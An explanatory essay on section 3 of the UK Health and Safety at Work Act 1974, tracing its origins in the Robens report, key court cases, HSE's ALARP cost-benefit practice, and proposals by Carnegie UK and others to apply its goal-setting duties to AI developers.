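# Section 3 of the UK Health and Safety at Work Act as a Model for AI Developers

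## What the 1974 Act requires and why it was written that way

Section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* obliges employers in Great Britain to run their businesses without exposing non-employees to risks to their health or safety, so far as is reasonably practicable. Non-employees include customers, contractors, visitors, neighbours and passers-by. Breaching this duty is a crime. "Reasonably practicable" means that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost, time and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

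Section 3 refers to no particular industry, machine or substance, which is much of why it appeals to people concerned with AI. A company that builds frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) may endanger people who have never dealt with it, and its technology changes faster than Parliament can write rules. Chemical manufacturers posed a similar problem for lawmakers fifty years ago. Most AI companies are employers, so the 1974 Act already applies to them if they operate in Britain. What it requires of them is a separate question from what a new law modelled on section 3 could require of AI developers.

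### The law before 1974

In May 1970 the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the nationalised coal industry, to review the law on safety at work. *Safety and Health at Work* (Robens Committee, 1972) began with the annual toll of about 1,000 deaths, half a million injuries and 23 million lost working days. The yearly death rate in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s. But the Committee could find no clear trend within the 1960s, and it suspected that the traditional method was losing its effectiveness.

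Before the 1974 Act, Britain passed a law about each danger after it had hurt someone. By 1972 this had produced nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules, administered in England alone by five government departments and seven inspectorates. Much of this law was out of date. Regulations on cutting files by hand (1903) and making felt hats (1902) were still in force, and the rules for chemical works dated from 1922, long before petrochemical plants reached their modern scale. Replacing old rules was slow. New regulations under the main factory and office statutes took an average of five years to go from first draft to law, and one set took fifteen.

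Despite its size, the system left out some five million people, who worked in places that no safety statute covered, among them schools, hospitals, airports and road haulage depots. Elsewhere the statutes overlapped, and officials lost time working out which applied. The Committee gave the example of Dudgeons Wharf, a London tank farm where contractors were demolishing empty oil tanks. The fire brigade thought the site might be a matter for the factory inspector. The factory inspector could not tell whether the Factories Act or the construction regulations applied, and asked a superior. The site exploded two weeks later, before the question was settled. The Committee blamed the legal confusion for the delay in deciding who was best equipped to advise, but not for the explosion.

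Complying with the regulations also prevented fewer accidents than one might expect. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months and counted 270 reportable accidents. They could attribute only 50 to clear breaches of regulations. The rest came mostly from working habits, untidy sites and human error, and the inspectors thought more regulations would not have prevented them.

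The Committee thought the volume of detailed law had led employers and workers to treat safety as something inspectors imposed from outside, when the main responsibility lay with "those who create the risks and those who work with them". It named apathy as the chief cause of accidents. History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*, written for the report's fiftieth anniversary, acknowledges that some critics think the whole philosophy naive. The evidence on obsolete rules and gaps in coverage is much harder to dispute, and it does not depend on the claim about apathy.

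### General duties, with detail underneath

The Committee proposed a single Act that would open with the basic responsibilities of employers and employees and leave technical detail to regulations and codes of practice, which ministers and experts could revise without a new statute. One national authority would run the system. Some lawyers objected that a statement of general principles would only repeat the common law, the judge-made law under which an injured person can sue. The Committee replied that few laymen knew the common law. It also had inspectors in mind, because a general duty would give them authority over dangers that no specific rule yet covered.

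For the most serious hazards, such as bulk stores of dangerous chemicals, the Committee wanted licensing in addition to the general duties, so that an operator would need permission before starting. It wanted ministers to use licences sparingly, partly because they are expensive to administer and partly because people might come to think that the licensing authority, rather than the operator, was responsible for controlling the risk.

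The Conservative government introduced a Bill in January 1974, which fell when Parliament was dissolved the next month, and the new Labour government introduced a similar one with additions (Commercial Motor, *An outline of the new law*). Michael Foot, the Labour employment secretary, told the Commons in April that the Bill went well beyond Robens on enforcement and trade union rights (Hansard, 1974). Some critics feared that Parliament would lower standards by sweeping away specific rules. Lord Hughes answered them for the government in the Lords in June (Hansard, 1974). He argued that the general duties were a safety net that would let inspectors demand improvements even where no regulations applied. The government had not made these duties absolute because breaching them was a crime. Stricter requirements on particular dangers would come in regulations.

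The Act set up two bodies, although Robens had wanted one. The Health and Safety Commission was created in 1974 to make policy, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in 1975 to inspect workplaces and enforce the law. They merged in April 2008 under the HSE's name. The HSE is now Great Britain's national regulator for health and safety at work and shares enforcement with local authorities and some other bodies.

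### How the public came into it

Before 1974 the main workplace statutes protected only employees, with a few exceptions. The Robens Committee compared this to an "invisible ring-fence" with the public left outside. In 1964 the jib of a crane at Brent Cross in north London fell on a passing coach and killed seven passengers. The official inquiry recommended that Parliament consider extending the Factories Act to cover the public, but no one acted on this. In another case a factory inspector found a faulty spin-dryer in a laundry. The owner moved it to a self-service launderette, where the safety statutes did not apply because nobody worked there, and it seriously injured two children. Inspectorates had generally maintained that rules protecting workers would automatically protect the public, but the Committee did not find this "entirely convincing".

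The Committee's proposals for protecting the public were fairly modest. Ministers should be able to make regulations to protect the public from industrial and commercial operations, and inspectors should have the power and the duty to consider public safety. The Committee did not want the new authority to be responsible for public safety in general, which would have spread its experts too thin. Crowd control at sporting events, for example, would stay with the police and the Home Office. The Committee's outline of the general principles that should open the Act listed what employers owed to their workers and what employees should do for themselves and others, but included no general duty on employers towards the public.

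Section 3 imposes that duty, which applies from day to day without a minister first having to identify a danger. In this respect, Parliament gave outsiders more protection than Robens had spelled out. The protection is still tied to work, however. The Bill's long title, in Hansard for March 1974, covered risks to others "in connection with the activities of persons at work", which does not include every danger to the public.

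### Section 3, subsection by subsection

Section 3(1), a single sentence, requires "every employer", whatever the size or trade, to "conduct his undertaking" in a suitable way. An undertaking is the business or enterprise that the duty-holder (the person or company under the duty) carries on. Older statutes had mostly applied to kinds of premises, which produced odd results. Robens noted that parts of the Royal Opera House were legally factories, other parts were shops, and the rest was neither. Attaching the duty to the undertaking avoids that problem because the duty can cover what the business does outside its own premises.

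The section protects "persons not in his employment who may be affected thereby", who need not be customers or have any contract with the employer. The employer must ensure that they are not exposed to "risks to their health or safety", so on its face the duty can be breached before anyone is injured. When MPs complained that the Bill ignored mental illness, Lord Hughes replied, in Hansard, that "health" covered every form of damage to health arising from work activities. The section does not cover financial loss, unfair treatment or invasion of privacy unless they lead to a risk to someone's health or safety.

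Section 3(2) puts a parallel duty on self-employed people, to protect themselves as well as others. The Act originally applied this duty to all of them. Since 1 October 2015, under the Deregulation Act 2015, it has applied only to those who conduct "an undertaking of a prescribed description", meaning one that regulations describe. Ministers can define these undertakings by type of activity, or by whether the work may put other people at risk. The amendment did not change section 3(1), so companies with employees have the same duty as before.

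Section 3(3) requires employers and self-employed people to tell those whom their work may affect about aspects of it that might harm their health or safety, but only in cases that regulations specify. This shows that Parliament saw disclosure to the public as a separate obligation, for ministers to impose case by case.

### One machine and three groups of people

An example helps to distinguish section 3 from the neighbouring sections. Suppose a company makes metal presses and runs one in its own workshop beside a street. It sells another of the same design to a customer, whose staff operate it.

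Section 2 of the 1974 Act requires a company to protect the health, safety and welfare of its employees, including a worker at its press. It lists safe equipment and systems of work, safe handling of substances, training and supervision, and a safe workplace and working environment. It also requires consultation with trade union safety representatives and, in most cases, a written safety policy. Section 3 covers a passer-by who could be hit if the press threw a piece of metal through an open window. It does not mention welfare, and it has no comparable list, so the company has to work out which guards, screens or changes of layout would keep the street safe.

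Section 6 protects the customer's staff by placing duties on anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an "article for use at work", such as a press. They must, so far as is reasonably practicable, design and build it to be safe when people at work set, use, clean or maintain it. They must arrange the necessary testing, give buyers adequate information on safe use, and send revisions if a serious risk comes to light later. Designers and manufacturers must also carry out any research needed to discover risks and to remove or reduce them. The Robens Committee had asked for duties on manufacturers because the old law put nearly all the burden on whoever used a machine, including the expense of fixing hazards that the designer could have avoided. It acknowledged that designers might struggle to predict what a court would call dangerous, and that clumsy rules could hold up innovation.

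Section 6 has limits that section 3 lacks. It excludes risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen and matters outside the company's control, although an importer is not excused because the design or manufacture took place abroad. A maker can also pass on part of the duty if the buyer promises in writing to take specified safety steps. Most importantly, apart from fairground equipment, which Parliament added later, the section covers only use at work, so it does not protect a member of the public who uses a product at home. Ministers have since said that it applies to AI software used at work, in reply to a question published in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*.

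The duties can overlap. The customer in the example is also an employer, so it owes its own staff a duty under section 2 whatever the maker has done. If the maker sends engineers to repair the press, the maker's undertaking may affect the customer's staff, so section 3 applies alongside section 6. Robens regarded such overlap as a benefit because workers are better protected when several duty-holders must protect them.

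### Goal-setting law and what fills it in

Lawyers and regulators call this goal-setting law because it states the result to be achieved and leaves the duty-holder to choose the means. Such law does not become outdated as quickly as a specification, but an employer may not know how much is enough, as the Robens Committee acknowledged. The committee proposed putting layers of detail under the general duty and pointed to asbestos as a model. Regulations of 1969 required employers to keep workers from breathing dangerous amounts of dust, and the Factory Inspectorate published the actual figures in a technical note that it could revise as the science changed.

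Regulations under the 1974 Act are binding law, and they can be strict where a general duty is flexible. An approved code of practice has less legal force. *Reflections on Robens* (Myers, 2022) explains that the regulator approves the code under section 16, and section 17 allows a court to treat it as evidence of what the law required. An employer may still depart from the code if it can show that it met the duty another way. Robens wanted regulations only where a code had been considered and "found wanting", but admitted that regulations sometimes worked very well. After the Power Presses Regulations of 1965, reported accidents at the machines they covered fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971.

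The rulebook did not shrink as much as the Committee had hoped. Myers, a former HSE official, recalls that European directives brought in more prescriptive rules from the mid-1980s. A government review in the early 1990s found wide support for the framework of the 1974 Act but judged the law beneath it "too voluminous, complicated and fragmented". The general duties remain in force, and employers have always had more detailed rules to guide them as well.

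HSE says that goal-setting law applies to AI in the workplace as it does to any other technology, and that employers must assess the risks where a use of AI affects health and safety. It describes benchmarks for the safe use of AI as still developing, and is helping to write them. Until that work is further along, employers using AI can follow the general duty, but they have fairly little of the detail that a firm with a power press could look up.

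## How courts and the regulator have applied section 3

An employer with no regulation or code to follow has to work out how much precaution is enough from court judgments and from HSE's guidance to its inspectors. The courts took more than half a century to settle the main points, starting 25 years before the Act with a case about a death in a coal mine.

### Gross disproportion

A section of underground roadway collapsed and killed Mr Edwards as he walked along it. His widow sued the National Coal Board. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to keep such roads secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains that an owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to prevent the breach. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, a digest of safety cases, the Board argued that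 shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive.

The Court of Appeal found for the widow. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. The owner has a defence only if the burden so outweighs the risk that there is "a gross disproportion between them". The owner must therefore take a precaution even if its burden somewhat outweighs the risk.

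*Edwards* was a compensation claim under an older statute, not a criminal case, as the trade magazine SHP points out in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*. HSE nevertheless takes its definition of "reasonably practicable" from the judgment. It acknowledges in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the courts have given no authoritative list of what makes a cost grossly disproportionate.

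### Danger without injury, and other people's work

In 1989 the Science Museum in London faced charges under the 1974 Act after an inspection of its water cooling plant (arts minister's Commons answer, Hansard, November 1989). Inspectors had found the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease in two cooling towers. Nobody had caught the disease, and the museum's trustees argued that the prosecution had shown no actual risk to the public. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 1993. Lord Justice Steyn gave "risks" its ordinary meaning, which includes the possibility of danger, so prosecutors since then have not had to wait for someone to fall ill. He thought the trustees' narrower reading would make section 3 much harder to enforce and weaken a central part of the Act.

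The next dispute was over whether a contractor's work counts as part of an employer's undertaking. Associated Octel ran a chemical plant at Ellesmere Port, which it shut each year for maintenance. In June 1990 a contractor's employee, Mr Cuthbert, was cleaning the lining of a tank there with acetone from an old paint bucket when his light bulb broke and set fire to the vapour. He was badly burned. Octel argued that it had no right to control how independent contractors did their work. According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1996), Lord Hoffmann said in the House of Lords that Octel had confused liability for someone else's wrongdoing with a duty of its own. Running the plant was Octel's undertaking, and having the tank repaired was part of running it, so Octel had to set whatever reasonably practicable conditions would make the job safe. Octel had a permit system for contractors, but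 the prosecution produced evidence that staff operated it perfunctorily.

Whether an activity belongs to the undertaking is a question of fact in each case. HSE tells its inspectors that control over the place and the conditions of work is very important, though not always decisive.

Section 3 also covers non-commercial undertakings. In November 2007 an Old Bailey jury convicted the office of the Metropolitan Police Commissioner under the section. Two years earlier, officers had shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes at Stockwell Underground station after mistaking him for a suicide bomber. The Crown Prosecution Service had decided that it lacked the evidence to charge any individual officer. The section 3 charge concerned how the force had planned and run the operation, and the judge fined the office £175,000. The wording of section 3 was wide enough to cover armed policing, though few people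 in 1974 can have had that in mind.

### Real risks and everyday ones

*R v Porter* (2008) limited the duty to real risks, as opposed to fanciful or hypothetical ones. A three-year-old boy jumped from some steps in a school playground and hurt his head. In hospital he contracted MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant infection, and he died. A jury convicted the headmaster, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the prosecution had not shown a real risk.

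The case summary *Regina v Porter* quotes Lord Justice Moses as saying that no single test separates the two. He looked instead for relevant factors. Children had used the steps day after day with the same level of supervision, there was no record of an earlier accident, and nobody had found anything wrong with the steps. According to Estates Gazette, an expert with 30 years in health and safety testified that he had never known such a well-constructed flight of external steps to come under scrutiny under the Act. The clean record mattered a good deal, which makes *Porter* less useful to a defendant whose activity is too new to have one.

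### What the prosecution has to prove

*R v Chargot*, which the House of Lords decided in December 2008, is the leading case on proof. In January 2003 a dumper truck overturned on a farm and buried its driver under the load, and nobody ever established why. According to Casemine's *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v*, the driver's employer was charged under section 2, the principal contractor under section 3, and a director under section 37, which covers the liability of company officers. The defendants argued that the prosecution had to identify what they had done wrong.

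The Lords disagreed. Lord Hope said that sections 2 and 3 describe a result the employer must achieve, and that the prosecution has only to prove that the employer did not achieve it. Section 40 of the Act then requires the employer to show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The prosecution must prove its part beyond reasonable doubt, but the employer need only show that its defence is more likely than not to be true. The defendants objected that reversing the burden of proof was incompatible with the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights, but the Lords found it proportionate.

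Lord Hope distinguished cases with an accident from cases without one, in a passage that the Court of Appeal quoted at length in *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009). Where someone has been injured at work, "the facts will speak for themselves", but where nobody has, the prosecution must identify the particular risk and prove in what respects the employer fell short. The *Science Museum* principle therefore still applies, but a prosecutor who acts before any harm occurs must gather more evidence.

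*EGS* arose from the death of a nine-year-old boy in 2006. He leaned through a gap beside some electric gates, pressed the exit button on the inner side of the pillar, and was crushed as the gates opened. The trial judge dismissed the section 3 charge against the firm that had installed the electrics, ruling that the prosecution could not show that the risk was foreseeable or that the firm's conduct was connected to the accident. The Court of Appeal reinstated the charge. It held that the prosecution had to show a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful, but did not have to prove that anyone could have foreseen it or that the firm had caused the death. The boy's death and the presence of a button within a child's reach were enough to require the firm to answer the charge.

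Foreseeability becomes relevant at the defence stage. In a 2011 judgment on two companies, Tangerine Confectionery and Veolia, the Court of Appeal observed that an employer can hardly take practicable steps against a danger that nobody could foresee. Local Government Lawyer interprets the judgment as also making foreseeability relevant to whether a risk is material, so *EGS* may not have fully settled that question. Either way, an employer who claims that nobody could have foreseen the danger will probably have to persuade the jury of it.

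In *C-T Aviation Solutions Ltd v Regina (Health and Safety Executive)* (2015), the Court of Appeal applied these rules to a company whose work was design. After the 2007 terrorist attack on Glasgow Airport, British airports had to keep public vehicles 30 metres from their terminals where they could. C-T Aviation, a small engineering firm, redesigned the roads at Luton Airport so that passengers from the new drop-off zone had to cross an access road. In May 2009 a lorry killed Mary Whiting, aged 79, on one of the new crossings. The prosecution argued that the layout should have kept pedestrians and traffic apart, or at least that the crossing should have been wider and had give-way lines.

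C-T Aviation argued that crossing a road is an ordinary risk that society tolerates, an argument similar to one that had succeeded in *Porter*. This time the court held that the judge had been right to leave the question to the jury, which had convicted the firm. The firm had to pay a £70,000 fine and £30,000 in costs. A different jury had already acquitted the lorry driver of causing death by careless driving. A company can thus commit a section 3 offence through a design it has finished and handed over, even if a court clears the driver.

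### How HSE judges whether a risk is low enough

Most employers never put numbers into Lord Justice Asquith's computation. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable") tells inspectors to start by comparing an employer's precautions with relevant good practice, meaning standards that HSE recognises as satisfying the law. As with an approved code, an employer may depart from good practice if it shows that its own measures work at least as well. A standard does not become compulsory just because a few companies have adopted it, and a company that has been stricter than the law requires may relax its precautions to the recognised level.

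With a new technology there may be no relevant good practice. HSE then expects the employer to follow existing practice as far as it applies, ask what more it could do, and apply the *Edwards* test to those further measures. In HSE's examples, £1 million is clearly too much to spend on preventing five bruised knees, but clearly not too much to spend on preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people. In less obvious cases, a cost-benefit analysis may help, although HSE does not accept one as the sole argument or as a reason to do less than good practice requires.

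The analysis puts a money value on the harm that a precaution would prevent and compares it with the precaution's cost. The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft kept by the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA) that summarises HSE's view, gives the rule that an employer may reject a measure if its cost divided by its benefit is greater than a "disproportion factor". HSE has no formula for this factor. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE gave to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) recommends 10 for pipelines, unless a company has already established its own figure.

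### A worked illustration

Suppose that an accident at a plant would kill ten people, and that the chance of it is 1 in 10,000 a year. A precaution costing £200,000 would last 20 years and cut the chance to 1 in 100,000. (The figures are invented.) With each death prevented worth £2 million, the benefit is:

(1/10,000 − 1/100,000) × 10 deaths × 20 years × £2 million = £36,000

The precaution costs about five and a half times its benefit, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. At a disproportion factor of 3, the employer must spend up to £108,000, which is less than the precaution costs, so the employer does not have to take it. At a factor of 10, the limit is £360,000 and the employer must pay for the precaution.

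The £2 million is close to HSE's current figure for the cost of a fatal workplace accident to individuals, which is £2,012,000 in 2025 prices (*Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*). UKOPA prefers a minimum of about £2.5 million, which is HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million adjusted for inflation. HSE also discounts future safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5% a year. Using UKOPA's figure or discounting the benefits would not change the answer, but a different estimate of the probability would.

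| Assumption changed | Benefit | Limit at factor 3 | Limit at factor 10 | Is the £200,000 precaution required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £36,000 | £108,000 | £360,000 | Only at 10 |
| £2.5 million per death | £45,000 | £135,000 | £450,000 | Only at 10 |
| Benefits discounted at 1.5% a year | about £31,000 | about £93,000 | about £309,000 | Only at 10 |
| Both probabilities ten times higher | £360,000 | £1,080,000 | £3,600,000 | At both |
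| Both probabilities ten times lower | £3,600 | £10,800 | £36,000 | At neither |

HSE warns that employers often know little about how frequent an accident would be or how many people it would kill, and wants them to test their assumptions. Irish guidance that UKOPA summarises goes further. It advises employers to fall back on the precautionary principle if nobody can estimate the benefit with enough certainty, and not to treat the uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

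Which factor applies depends partly on how much risk people already face. UKOPA reports HSE's limits as a person's yearly chance of being killed. A risk above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, is unacceptable unless there are exceptional reasons. A risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable" for both. A risk between those limits is tolerable only if the employer has taken every reasonably practicable measure. These limits are guidelines, not law. They go back to the Sizewell B inquiry, whose 1986 report recommended that HSE publish tolerable levels of risk (HSE, 1992).

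If the accident in the illustration would always kill the same ten neighbours, each of them faces a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which is the limit for the public, and a factor near 10 seems appropriate. If it would kill whichever ten people were passing, the risk to any one person is far smaller. HSE therefore also considers societal risk, which is how likely an accident is to kill a given number of people, whoever they are. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which HSE wrote for its major-hazard inspectors, adds that if a measure moves risk on to other people, the added risk to them reduces the measure's benefit.

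### Notices, prosecutions and fines

The Act lets inspectors enter workplaces, examine what they find, take samples and require people to answer questions. If they find a breach, they can serve an improvement notice, which gives the employer a deadline for fixing it. A prohibition notice stops an activity that carries a risk of serious injury. An employer can appeal to an employment tribunal, as an electrical subcontractor did in *Rotary Yorkshire Ltd v Hague* (2014) after inspectors found exposed conductors in a high-voltage room on a Leeds building site. The tribunal upheld the notice, and the company appealed to the High Court. Ignoring a notice is itself a crime, and the operator of Luton Airport was convicted of both that and breaching section 3.

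Fines for companies have no upper limit. Under a sentencing guideline in force since February 2016, courts in England and Wales consider how blameworthy the company was, how much harm it risked and how large its turnover is, so a big company pays far more than a small one for the same failing. Faltec, a manufacturer, was fined a total of £1.6 million in 2017, partly for a section 3 offence involving legionella, the bacterium in the Science Museum's towers. 2 Hare Court (2019), a barristers' chambers, reports that the judge put Faltec's culpability for the legionella offences at the top of the medium range. The dangers were very well known, and an approved code of practice had warned about "dead legs", stretches of pipe where water stagnates.

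Under section 37, a director or manager is also guilty if the company committed its offence with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. The director in *Chargot* had to pay a £75,000 fine and £100,000 in costs. A law passed in 2008 made the same offence punishable by up to two years in prison, according to CMS's *R v Chargot*. Lord Hope declined to set a fixed rule on what prosecutors must prove about an officer's state of mind, SHP reports, but the *Chargot* director's own account of his control over the work was enough for a jury to infer neglect.

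Victims cannot use section 3 to claim compensation, because section 47 of the Act rules out civil claims for breach of the general duties. They can still sue for negligence, but they normally have to prove fault. In England and Wales, anyone other than an inspector needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions to start a prosecution, so victims cannot easily bring one themselves. If HSE decides not to prosecute, a family can ask a court to review the decision. One mother did so in the High Court in 2003, after her son's death (*Pullen, R (on the application of) v Health & Safety Executive*).

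### Which cases HSE takes on

A great deal depends on what HSE chooses to pursue, and it pursues much less than section 3 covers. HSE's *Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974* gives high priority to construction and other major hazards, and generally lower priority to anything outside HSE's programmes. Where another regulator has responsibilities, HSE will not normally investigate an injury to a non-employee unless there are signs that a breach of section 3 was the probable cause or a significant factor. Even then, it looks for a high level of risk or a need to act in the interests of justice.

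It lists fourteen such areas, among them doctors' clinical judgement, road traffic, deaths in custody, large reservoirs and consumer safety. Where another body's legislation deals with all the relevant risks, HSE will generally treat compliance with that legislation as satisfying the 1974 Act. To decide who should lead an investigation, HSE asks which authority has better powers and better knowledge of the risk, and whether one of them already inspects the business. HSE can still step in if there is serious and imminent danger and the other authority cannot be reached or lacks the power to act at once. It may then serve a prohibition notice, after which it is supposed to hand the matter back.

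The exclusion of consumer goods is almost as old as the Act. In October 1975 Michael Foot, the minister who had taken the Bill through the Commons, wrote to the Health and Safety Commission that it was not responsible for the safety of products sold to the public. HSE still does not ordinarily investigate cases involving these products if consumer protection law provides an adequate penalty. Neither the letter nor the policy changes section 3, so a company can owe the duty where HSE is unlikely to enforce it.

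Work-related incidents killed 87 members of the public in 2023/24, 19 more than the year before, according to Riskex's *HSE Fatality Statistics 2023/2024*. The total does not separate out deaths that involved a breach of section 3, or measure whether the fear of prosecution prevented others. The rise is also hard to interpret, because numbers this small can rise because of a few accidents with several victims each.

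## Proposals to extend the approach to software and AI, 2018 to 2026

In May 2018 Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, asked the government whether section 6 of the 1974 Act, which covers articles for use at work, applied to AI. He asked about three kinds of workplace software: programs that control physical things, programs that design articles for use at work, and programs that support human decisions affecting people's health and safety. He also asked whether testing regimes existed for each. He had worked on the question, numbered HL8200, with William Perrin, a former civil servant and a trustee of the charity Carnegie UK.

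Baroness Buscombe answered for the Department for Work and Pensions on 5 June. In her reply, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, she said that section 6 applies to AI and machine learning software, but she did not address the three kinds separately. The Act requires whatever testing is necessary without specifying a method, so suppliers must develop tests "sufficient to demonstrate that their product is safe".

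Suppliers therefore had a duty but very little way of knowing whether they had met it. A company selling a machine learning system in 2018 had to choose its own tests and decide what result was good enough. A minister's answer also does not bind the courts, so a company that supplied only software could still dispute whether it had supplied an article for use at work. The Act defines such an article as plant, which includes machinery and equipment, or a component of plant.

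### A duty of care for social media

Perrin was also working with Lorna Woods, professor of internet law at the University of Essex, on a broader use of health and safety law. In 2018 and 2019 they proposed a statutory duty of care for social media companies. Parliament would require the companies to protect others from harm, and a regulator would enforce the duty. Carnegie UK's *Response to Committee on Standards in Public Life Review* (2019) describes it as a duty to reduce reasonably foreseeable harms, based on established frameworks such as health and safety.

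The duty concerned the design of the whole service, not individual posts. What a user sees online depends on the company's code, its terms of service and how much it spends on enforcing them, all of which the company chooses. Woods and Perrin wanted the company to ask beforehand whether its recommendation algorithm was promoting harmful videos, rather than only find and remove them afterwards. They treated running the platform as the company's "undertaking", the term used in the 1974 Act.

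The duty Woods and Perrin proposed is closer to ordinary negligence than section 3 is. In Carnegie UK's account, a company should take reasonable steps to prevent a material risk that it could foresee. Under section 3, the prosecution does not have to prove foreseeability, and the employer must keep adding precautions until the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A regulator could, however, enforce the Woods and Perrin duty without waiting for a victim to sue.

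The government adopted a duty of care in its Online Harms White Paper of April 2019, "though not fully as we envisaged", as Carnegie UK put it. The resulting Online Safety Act 2023 has the stated aim of making services safe by design, but it imposes separate duties on platforms and search engines rather than a single general duty. Companies must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce that risk. If children are likely to use the service, the company must do the same for several listed kinds of content that are harmful to children. Other duties cover complaints, record-keeping, privacy and freedom of expression, and the largest platforms have additional duties.

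The main safety duties in the Online Safety Act 2023 depend on categories of content, so a new danger may need a new category before the law covers it, whereas section 3 needs no such list. Codes of practice also have more force under the 2023 Act. A platform that follows the code written by Ofcom, the communications regulator, counts as having complied with the duty, while an approved code under the 1974 Act is only evidence of what the law required. Ofcom enforces the duties mainly through civil penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

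Some of this detail exists because platforms carry speech. A company with a broad duty to prevent harm might remove lawful posts as a precaution, and in 2022 ministers dropped the Bill's duties on legal content harmful to adults after objections to that risk. The same concern applies to what a chatbot writes, but hardly at all to an AI agent that breaks into somebody's computer.

### Carnegie UK's case for the 1974 Act

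Carnegie UK later applied the same approach to AI. Its two fullest papers on the subject are Carnegie UK (2022), written for the Commons Science and Technology Committee, and Carnegie UK (2023), a response to the government's white paper on AI. The white paper had proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, on the grounds that early rules might stifle innovation.

Both papers start from external costs, which are costs of a business decision that fall on other people. In an invented example, a company could save £1 million by not testing an AI system, but the untested system would do £3 million of harm to workers, customers and third parties. Without regulation, the company would skip the tests, and society would lose £2 million overall. Regulation can correct this by making the company count the harm as its own cost when it decides whether to test. Carnegie UK advised using methods that already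 work before trying "new uncertain models", and its main example of a working method was the 1974 Act.

On its own, though, the argument justifies spending on precautions only up to the cost of the harm they prevent. Section 3 can require an employer to spend several times that amount. Anyone who wants the same standard for AI needs a further reason, such as that the people exposed never agreed to the risk.

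Carnegie UK wanted the Act's approach to be a baseline for every use of AI, with extra rules for sectors that needed them. A duty about a company's systems and processes does not have to change whenever the technology does. It would also stop companies from escaping scrutiny by claiming that AI is special. The 2022 paper added that the approach would avoid the need for new primary legislation on AI.

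The last claim goes too far. The 1974 Act already applies to AI at work, and its design may well suit AI in general, but the Act itself covers only risks to health or safety from work activities. Carnegie UK pointed out that data protection law covers some of what the Act leaves out. Parliament would have to pass new legislation to cover the rest.

The workplace case was stronger, and Carnegie UK thought that companies and officials had neglected it. In November 2022 an Amazon representative, Brian Palmer, gave evidence to the Commons business committee about the AI that the company used to monitor its warehouse workers, and twice spoke of improving processes "on the fly". Afterwards Carnegie UK (2022) suggested that the committee ask such companies whether anyone had tested the warehouse software for safety under section 6, whether any of it had failed, and what risk assessments they carried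 out before rapid software updates to robots working close to people.

### Who tests, and what to do before the evidence is in

Section 6 mattered to Carnegie UK largely because it makes the supplier pay for testing. A firm that buys an AI system may find it too complex to assess, and the supplier created the risk. Carnegie UK assumed that insurers would also expect to see tests. It wanted the government to fund HSE properly to enforce section 6 for AI, and to work towards an international testing institute that was sufficiently independent of AI companies. Such an institute would help with the main weakness in Baroness Buscombe's answer, which is that a supplier that devises its own tests has an interest in passing them.

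Carnegie UK recommended the precautionary principle for dangers that were not yet well understood. It used the version that a government group on risk assessment published in 2002, after the controversies over mad cow disease and genetically modified food. The principle applies when there is good reason to believe that harm may occur, but scientists cannot assess the risk confidently enough in the time available. This version lets a risky activity go ahead under supervision while evidence accumulates, although many people understand the principle as a reason to prohibit things. Carnegie UK thought that the Online Safety Bill would have been much simpler if ministers had followed this version throughout.

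The approach depends on the developer being able to stop or change course if the evidence is unfavourable. That is realistic for a model that a company runs on its own computers, but much less so for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Carnegie UK agreed with the government that a new AI regulator covering all sectors would cause confusion and conflict with existing experts. It wanted sector regulators to stay in charge, but doubted that they had the staff or powers they needed. Ofcom had permission to recruit 300 people for online safety, on top of about 1,000 existing staff, but nothing comparable was on offer for AI. Carnegie UK suggested a one-off increase in funding, followed by fees from AI suppliers. It also wanted a legal basis for regulators to share information, because the digital regulators' forum for cooperation was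 informal.

This arrangement works best when an AI system belongs to one sector. A hospital's diagnostic tool has an obvious regulator, but a general-purpose model may be in use in hospitals, banks and schools at once. Carnegie UK (2023) addressed part of this problem in its September evidence to a Lords inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It argued that the approach of the 1974 Act could apply to developing models as well as using them, and that developers and users should each be responsible for their own choices. It cited the 2020 *Bridges* case, in which the court said that South Wales Police should have checked its facial recognition software for bias. *Bridges* was about a user's duties under equality law, so it supports only the part of the argument about users.

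None of Carnegie UK's five papers from 2019 to 2023 cites section 3 by number. They rely on section 6 and on the general design of the Act, although one mentions people who enter workplaces and another mentions harm to "other people". This is slightly odd, because section 3 is not limited to people at work, so it fits the argument about external costs better.

### HSE's position

HSE divides its role in regulating AI into three parts. It regulates uses of AI that affect health and safety in the workplaces where it enforces the law. It also regulates AI in the design, manufacture and supply of machinery and other products for use at work. The third part covers AI that affects its role of protecting "people and places". That phrase is broad enough to include the public, but HSE does not explain how far it extends.

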